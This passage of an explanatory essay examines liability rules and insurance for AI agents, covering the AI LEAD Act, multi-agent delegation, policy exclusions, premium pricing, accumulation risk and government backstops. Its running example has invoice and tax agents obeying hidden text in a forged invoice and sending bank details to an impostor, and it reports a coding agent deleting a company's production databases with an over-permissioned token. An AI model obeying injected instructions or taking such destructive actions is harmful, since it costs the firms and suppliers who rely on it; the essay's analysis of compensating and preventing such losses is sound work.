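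Opponents say such rules would slow innovation. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. This objection is partly answered by the example above, in which strict liability mainly discourages uses that do more harm than good. But strict liability can also discourage beneficial uses, because companies do not capture all the benefits of their agents. If the agent in the example also saved the firm's suppliers 200 dollars a year through faster payments, its total benefits would exceed its harm, but strict liability would still stop the firm from using it. Lawsuits are also expensive, and small vendors may avoid useful products because they cannot predict what courts will decide.

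Republican senators at the hearing were more concerned about China. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst feared falling behind. This objection is weaker against liability than against a ban on developing new models, because developers would pay for harm in the American market wherever they were based. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from that market unless they appointed a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits. But a court would struggle to collect money from a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download, so American developers could bear costs that some of their competitors avoid.

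A compromise would be to apply stricter rules only to more dangerous agents. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, based on medieval English law about dogs, to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an owner controls them. A chatbot that gives bad advice would be like a Pomeranian, and a system that sets priorities in an emergency room would be like a pit bull, whose owner has to follow stricter rules. This makes sense in principle, but an agent's danger depends so heavily on its permissions that the classification would have to apply to each deployment rather than to the product.

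### Developer or deployer

The AI LEAD Act would place most of the liability on developers, a term that also covers agent vendors. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would dismiss the deployer from the case unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This division suits failures that only a developer or vendor can prevent, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text.

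It suits the invoice example less well. The manufacturing firm let its agent email anyone, which was careless but neither a modification nor intentional misuse. If the firm never had to pay outsiders, it would have little reason to buy the 200-dollar filter. State negligence law could still give it a reason to, if courts found no conflict with the federal act.

If deployers bore all the liability, developers would have little reason to harden their models. Letting a court divide the loss by fault is probably better, but it makes the trial longer and more expensive. For a loss of 50,000 dollars, lawyers and expert witnesses could easily cost more than the supplier recovered.

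### Companies that cannot pay

A company's assets limit its liability in much the same way as a cap in a contract. What it can expect to pay is

expected payment = p × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss and A is what the company owns. Suppose a vendor owns 1 million dollars, and its agents have a 1 percent chance each year of causing 10 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars a year, but the vendor expects to pay only 10,000.

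The vendor could halve the risk by spending 8,000 dollars a year on a safeguard, which would prevent 50,000 dollars of expected harm. Under strict liability, the vendor would not buy the safeguard, because doing so would lower its own expected payment by only 5,000 dollars. Under negligence, if the law required the safeguard, a vendor that bought it would owe nothing after an accident, so spending 8,000 dollars would save the vendor its full expected payment of 10,000 dollars. Strict liability can thus produce less care than negligence when companies are poor. If the safeguard cost more than 10,000 dollars, the vendor would not buy it under either rule.

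Large companies can also limit their potential losses by running risky agents through a subsidiary that owns very little. Even the richest developers could not pay for some disasters. Tran compares such disasters to nuclear accidents, for which governments often have to add to what private companies and insurers can provide. Compulsory insurance is one response, because it provides money that the company itself doesn't have.

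The AI LEAD Act would let a victim claim from the deployer as if it were the developer when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, though that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. A firm choosing between a large developer's model and a free one from abroad would therefore have a reason to consider who would pay if the model caused harm. But the rule could ruin a small deployer that had done nothing wrong.

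### Agents that choose other agents

Liability is harder to assign when an agent brings in another company's agent during a task. In the earlier example, suppose the invoice agent sent the supplier's bank details to the outside agent that checks tax numbers, and the tax agent obeyed the hidden text and passed the details to the impostor. Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog that current law fits such cases badly because it assumes a person chose a particular system.

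Under product liability law, the company that assembles a product is usually liable for the whole product, and the maker of a non-defective component usually is not. This rule is hard to apply here because the invoice agent's vendor never selected the tax agent as a component, and the two agents may have been combined for only a few seconds. A claim based on authority has a similar weakness, because nobody at the manufacturing firm authorised the tax agent to do anything. The supplier could instead sue several companies together for jointly causing its loss, but it would need records of what passed between the agents.

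Srinivasan also criticises AB 316 for not specifying which company loses the autonomy defence when several companies' agents interact. This criticism seems too pessimistic, since the law applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm. The more serious gap is that the law lacks guidance on how courts should divide the loss among those defendants.

Srinivasan suggests three rules for dividing liability. Suppose a court finds the tax agent's vendor 70 percent at fault and the invoice agent's vendor 30 percent, and the tax agent's vendor is bankrupt. Under proportional liability, each vendor owes only its own share, so the supplier recovers $15,000 of its $50,000 loss. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full $50,000 from the invoice agent's vendor, which then has to pursue the bankrupt vendor for the other $35,000.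 Under the third rule, the court would presume that the company behind the agent that delegated the task is mainly responsible, unless that company proves otherwise.

Legislators could also restrict delegation. A draft bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) summarised in June would bar agents from passing on a user's authority without the user's express, specific and revocable consent. The manufacturing firm would have to approve the use of the tax agent, and the court could trace the delegation to a human decision. But the rule is meant to protect users, and a busy employee might approve every request without checking who was behind the other agent.

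The presumption would probably help the supplier most, because the supplier knows which firm it sold goods to and can find out which agent that firm used, but may never learn that the tax agent existed. It would also give the invoice agent's vendor a reason to let its agent work only with identifiable partners that can afford to reimburse the vendor. Small vendors of specialised agents might lose business as a result, even if their agents were safe.

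## Insurance and shared funds

Insurance can compensate the supplier even when the vendor that owes it money cannot pay. Many companies each pay an insurer a fixed premium, and the insurer covers the losses of the few that have an accident. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as the $200,000 the manufacturing firm sent to an impostor. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes others, such as the supplier.

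### How insurance spreads losses and reduces them

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 2 percent chance a year of losing $200,000 because an AI agent pays a forged invoice. On average, 20 firms will lose this amount each year, for a total of $4 million. If each firm pays an insurer $4,000 a year plus a share of the insurer's costs and profit, none has to fear a ruinous loss. But the total loss stays the same, because spreading it does not stop any agent from paying an impostor.

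Insurers also have a reason to reduce losses, since they keep whatever they do not pay out. They can charge less to firms whose employees approve large payments, refuse to insure firms without that safeguard, and inspect firms to see whether the approvals happen. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. In 1894, property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, then a new cause of fires. Building codes later required products certified by such laboratories.

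The evidence that cyber insurance prevents losses is weaker. In a German survey that Trout and colleagues cite, insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. But insurers may have chosen firms that were already more careful. Trout and colleagues also note that the best quarter of large American cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the average. But that quarter is defined by its low payouts, so luck or high prices would also produce a gap.

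### What existing policies cover

According to an estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent coverage, which arises under policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses. Insurers have not charged for this risk and often do not know how large it is. Policyholders may benefit from silent coverage, but they find out whether they have it only after a loss, perhaps in court.

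| Policy | What it normally covers | Insurers' approach to AI in 2026 | What it might pay in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Others' claims over injury, damaged property and some advertising | Many have filed exclusions | Probably nothing, because the supplier lost only money |
| Professional liability | Claims that a service was faulty | Some want broad exclusions | The firm's claim against the vendor, if the vendor has this policy |
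| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's managers | Some want broad exclusions | Nothing, unless someone sues the managers |
| Cyber | Break-ins, lost data and sometimes fraud | Many add AI cover, often with low limits | The false payment, if the policy treats hidden text as fraud or an attack |
| Dedicated AI policy | Listed failures of AI systems | New and limited | The false payment, if the policy covers misdirected transactions |

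In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, published forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the insurer Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which denies cover for any claim attributable to anyone's use of AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to most other kinds of policy.

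Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG asked for permission to use its exclusions but told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply them. Bloomberg Law considers older exclusions, such as those for data loss or professional services, a greater worry for now because insurers can also apply them to AI claims.

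Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes cyber policies that now expressly cover security failures caused by AI, though a firm with 5 million dollars of cover might have only 500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS, using a valid access token with too many permissions. Nobody had broken in, so a cyber policy might not have paid. Insurance may therefore cover less of what goes wrong at firms that give their agents more freedom.

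A typical cyber policy covers a victim such as Hugging Face whether a person or an agent carried out the break-in. The company behind the agent may find it harder to claim on its professional liability policy. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that such a policy will generally require a wrongful act by the company, and that many policies exclude deliberate harm. Stewarts argues that a company does not intend what its agent does unprompted, but it is not yet clear whether this argument will succeed.

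Insurers and policyholders can also disagree about how many events occurred. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 false payments of 2,000 dollars each, and the firm must bear the first 5,000 dollars of loss from each event. The insurer owes 195,000 dollars if the payments count as one event, but nothing if they count as 100 events.

### Dedicated policies and certification

Some insurers now write policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers companies that design AI models and companies that use them. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for weaknesses before covering it and avoids models used for medical diagnosis or mental health. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes both insurers. It also reports that a property company tried to insure its AI agent as an employee but had to take out a special policy instead.

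Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is meant to cover cases where agents exceed their authority or act without required approval, and it may pay for misdirected transactions, so it might suit the manufacturing firm.

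Trout and colleagues say current policies have limits of at most 50 million dollars and are expensive and often narrow. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a declared model used for a declared purpose, so a vendor that switched models could leave its customers without cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could include almost any agent built on a large language model.

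Insurers can also rely on certification. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, was launched in 2025. To earn the certificate, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards and reach set scores in outside tests, which are repeated every quarter. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in general, requires testing but sets no scores. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the model developer or the cloud provider, so its certificate is weak evidence about failures that begin with either of them.

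The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company maintains AIUC-1, insures agents, and employs Trout and two of his co-authors. Their study discloses this where it compares AIUC-1 with three alternatives, but the company would still gain if insurers followed the study's advice to reward certification. Showing that certified agents cause smaller losses would require claims data, and Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that AI agents have no history of settled claims yet.

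### A plan for insuring agents

Trout and colleagues think large businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers work together on eight components.

| Component | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers pool reports of forged invoices that fooled agents, and what they cost |
| Research on shared disasters | They estimate how many policyholders' agents would fail together |
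| Standards | They agree on the minimum safeguards for an agent that makes payments |
| Contract design | They define whether 100 false payments are one event |
| Risk selection | They send the agent forged invoices before agreeing to cover it |
| Pricing | They charge less if an employee approves large payments |
| Monitoring | They repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model |
| Incident response and claims | They help stop the agent, save its logs and trace the money |

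The components depend on one another, which makes it hard to begin with any one of them. For example, an insurer may want to exclude losses caused by a defect in the developer's model. Without good logs, nobody can tell whether the model or the vendor's harness caused a false payment, so the exclusion would lead to disputes. Competing insurers may also prefer not to share their data.

The pricing method is the most original part. In slightly simplified notation, it is

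premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three factors adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that many policyholders will suffer losses at once. Insurers would estimate the probability by running the agent on realistic tasks, and the worst plausible severity by having experts attack it, so they would not have to wait years for claims.

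Suppose the agent obeys 2 percent of forged invoices in tests and the firm receives one such invoice a year. The expected loss is 4,000 dollars. With invented factors of 1.2 for the sector and 1.5 for accumulation, and a profit margin of 10 percent, the premium is 8,000 dollars. If the insurer applies a system factor of 0.25 because the firm requires human approval, the premium falls to 2,000 dollars. This safeguard costs 1,000 dollars and saves the firm 6,000 dollars a year in premiums.

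Such prices would also help customers that cannot judge an agent's safety themselves. If two agents do the same work and one costs 3,000 dollars less to insure, customers have a reason to choose it, which gives the other vendor a reason to improve. But testing an agent cannot show how many forged invoices criminals will send, so the insurer would still have to guess part of the probability of a loss.

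Xu and colleagues propose pricing the risk from logs of the agent's actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. In a simulated set of customers, this method had an average pricing error of 569 dollars per job, compared with 17,700 dollars when every user of a product was charged the same. They also wrote the rules that determined the losses, so the result is better evidence that flat prices are unfair than that the method would be accurate on real claims.

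They also point out that an accurate premium transfers a loss without reducing it. When they used the logs to trigger checks before risky actions, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent across 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents. The runs were real, but the losses were again estimates.

### When one failure causes many claims

Insurance works best when policyholders have accidents at different times. Accumulation risk is the danger that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not the losses are connected.

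If they are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total typically strays from its average, is

1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3 million dollars

Now suppose that losses come only from failures of three AI models, each used by a third of the policyholders. Each model has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a failure causes a loss under every policy that depends on it, or 333 million dollars in total. The standard deviation is now

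333 million × √(3 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 57 million dollars

| | Independent losses | Three shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly total | 10 million dollars | 10 million dollars |
| Standard deviation | About 3 million | About 57 million |
| Years without any loss | Almost none | About 97% |
| Years with losses of 333 million or more | Practically none | About 3% |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200 | About 19 million | About 333 million |

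European rules typically require insurers to hold enough money to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. If investors want a 10 percent return on the money held beyond the expected 10 million dollars, each premium rises by about 900 dollars in the independent case and about 32,000 dollars in the case with three shared models. Each policyholder's expected loss is 10,000 dollars in both cases. The insurer with three shared models could look very profitable for decades before it went bankrupt.

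Selling more policies doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q × (1 − q) × (s − n)^2

where q is the chance of a shared failure, s is the average loss per policy in a year with one, and n is the average in a normal year. The number of policies does not appear in the formula. If every policy in the example depended on one model, the standard deviation would be about 100,000 dollars per policy, however many the insurer sold. Using three models instead reduces it to about 57,000, so a wider choice of models would help.

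Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the business market for models reached through an online interface, which would leave out agents running on downloaded models. Real losses should also be less closely connected than in the example, because each developer sells several models with different weaknesses and most vendors keep another developer's model in reserve. A reserve model helps during an outage, but it cannot recover money that an agent has already sent to an impostor.

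Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the large insurance broker Aon, also worries about shared failures. According to AI Central, he said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model. Insurers mostly respond by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. These measures protect insurers but leave deployers without cover for failures they can do little to prevent.

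### Insuring one job at a time

A user could also insure a single job instead of buying cover for a year. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. Two of the paper's authors work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's software.

The user and the agent's provider first sign an agreement that describes the job and defines success. The user then puts the fee in escrow, where a third party holds it. An evaluator checks the result, and the fee goes to the provider if the job succeeded or back to the user if it didn't. Escrow is enough for a job such as writing a report, where the user risks only the fee.

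Other jobs require the user to hand over money before anyone can check the result, so the user can pay an underwriter to take on the risk. The underwriter estimates the chance of failure, quotes a premium and may require the provider to deposit collateral. In the paper's example, an agent charges 2 dollars to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges 20 cents and requires 1 dollar of collateral. If a covered failure occurs, the underwriter reimburses the user up to an agreed limit, and the provider may lose its collateral. Whether a job qualifies for underwriting depends on when the user gives up control of the money, so even a small payment can qualify. The user can also decline underwriting and accept the risk.

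Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions in which agents failed 15 percent of the time on average. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected payout, users chose cover for 45 percent of transactions, and their average losses were 61 percent lower than without an underwriter. When the underwriter doubled the premium, users chose cover for only 13 percent of transactions, and their losses were 24 percent lower than without an underwriter. Requiring collateral also stopped some risky jobs, which prevented roughly 15 to 20 percent of failures.

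The underwriter ended 1,412 dollars in debt when it added nothing to the premium, and 3,419 dollars ahead when it added 10 percent. With exactly fair premiums it should break even on average, so the debt reflects bad luck in one run, but it still needs a reserve to cover such losses. An underwriter that mistook every failure for a success treated all transactions as safe and lost far more, 67,483 dollars. Users chose its cover for 82 percent of transactions.

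The simulation makes the standard look better than it might be in practice. The measure of users' losses leaves out premiums, so part of the 61 percent is money users had already paid. Simulated transactions also fail independently, which rules out accumulation risk, and the researchers did not base the failure rates on real agents. The standard might repay the manufacturing firm for a false payment, but the supplier, which is not a party to the agreement, would receive nothing for its leaked bank details.

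### Mutual pools, layered cover and government backstops

Companies that cannot find enough insurance can jointly set up their own insurer, called a mutual. Shipowners have done this since the nineteenth century through protection and indemnity clubs. Members pay in advance, and the club can ask them for more after a bad year. The clubs share their largest claims with one another and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover losses above the amount they share. Because members pay for each other's accidents, they have a reason to want their club to inspect ships and turn away careless owners.

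Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for the developers of the most capable models, based on one owned by American nuclear operators. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators also set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and the mutual charges lower premiums to operators with good results. Serious incidents then fell sharply, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so the mutual explains only part of the drop.

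A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than a shipowners' club. If three developers shared the $333 million loss from the earlier example equally, each would pay $111 million. That would give them a strong reason to watch each other, but they would have to let inspectors working for their rivals examine their models. They might also use the mutual to keep out new competitors, for example by demanding safeguards that only a large company can afford.

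The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law on nuclear accidents, combines private insurance with a shared fund. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first 500 million dollars of damage, the operators together cover about the next 13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. However, the law commits Congress only to doing what it considers necessary to compensate victims. After an accident that caused 20 billion dollars of damage, Congress would have to decide who pays the last 6.5 billion or so. The operators spread their portion across more than 90 reactors. If three AI developers had to split the same amount, each would owe more than 4 billion dollars.

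A government backstop is a commitment to pay for losses above a certain amount. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and halted construction projects that required it. A federal backstop helped bring insurers back. Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. They expect private markets to handle losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but to offer virtually no cover for disasters above about $50 billion.

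One proposal is for the government to commit itself in advance so that it can ask for something in return, such as stronger security, more disclosure or regular payments from developers. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private tester could produce.

### Objections and replies

Insurers have few records of losses caused by agents, and these go out of date quickly as models change. Zhu (2026) writes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance also developed before insurers had extensive claims data, with the help of scenarios and estimates of exposure. Nuclear insurers had even less data. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in every 20,000 years.

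These precedents show that insurers can start without much data, but cyber insurance has had limited success. Premiums rose abruptly after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021, and Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers at most a tenth of the economy's cyber losses. Testing the current version of an agent can make up for missing data on frequent failures better than on rare disasters. An agent that passes 1,000 tests in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that issues small refunds, but even one failure in 10,000 would matter for an agent that controls a power grid.

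Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, just as full repayment by the vendor would. If approval does not lower the premium, a fully insured firm saves 1,000 dollars a year by dropping approval. The insurer can set a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the firm pays itself. Approval cuts the yearly chance of loss from 2 to 0.5 percent, so the deductible would have to exceed about 67,000 dollars before approval saved the firm money. Many small firms buy insurance to avoid such a loss. A premium discount for approval would work better, provided the insurer can check that employees actually read the requests.

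Competition may weaken these conditions, because a customer can move to an insurer that asks fewer questions. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to insist on minimum safeguards. Insurance can also encourage criminals, who may expect larger payments from insured companies, and discounts for policyholders don't remove that incentive.

An insurer has no financial incentive to reduce harm above its policy limit, just as a company has none to reduce harm beyond what it can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $10 million a year. An insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $50,000 a year. It would therefore discount the premium by at most that much for a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even if the safeguard cost the developer $1 million and was plainly worth it.

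A mutual with a layer as large as the nuclear operators' would have most of the 10 billion dollars at stake, so it would have a much stronger reason to require the safeguard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the study, favours larger punitive damages for near misses. A company whose agent caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe would then pay for the risk it had taken while it still had the money. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

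A backstop can also become a subsidy if developers keep the profits from risky models while taxpayers cover the worst losses. Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers already bear this risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. They argue that a formal scheme could at least charge for it. They note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the American government a modest amount, but they call the terrorism backstop a straight subsidy.

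However, no American nuclear accident has ever exceeded the private layers, so those earnings do not show that the government charged enough. The right price for AI would be even harder to set. If the government had to cover $100 billion of damage, a fair fee would be $100 million a year if the annual chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion a year if it were 1 in 100. Nobody can yet tell which is closer. The safeguards a government demands in return for a backstop may therefore matter more than the fee.
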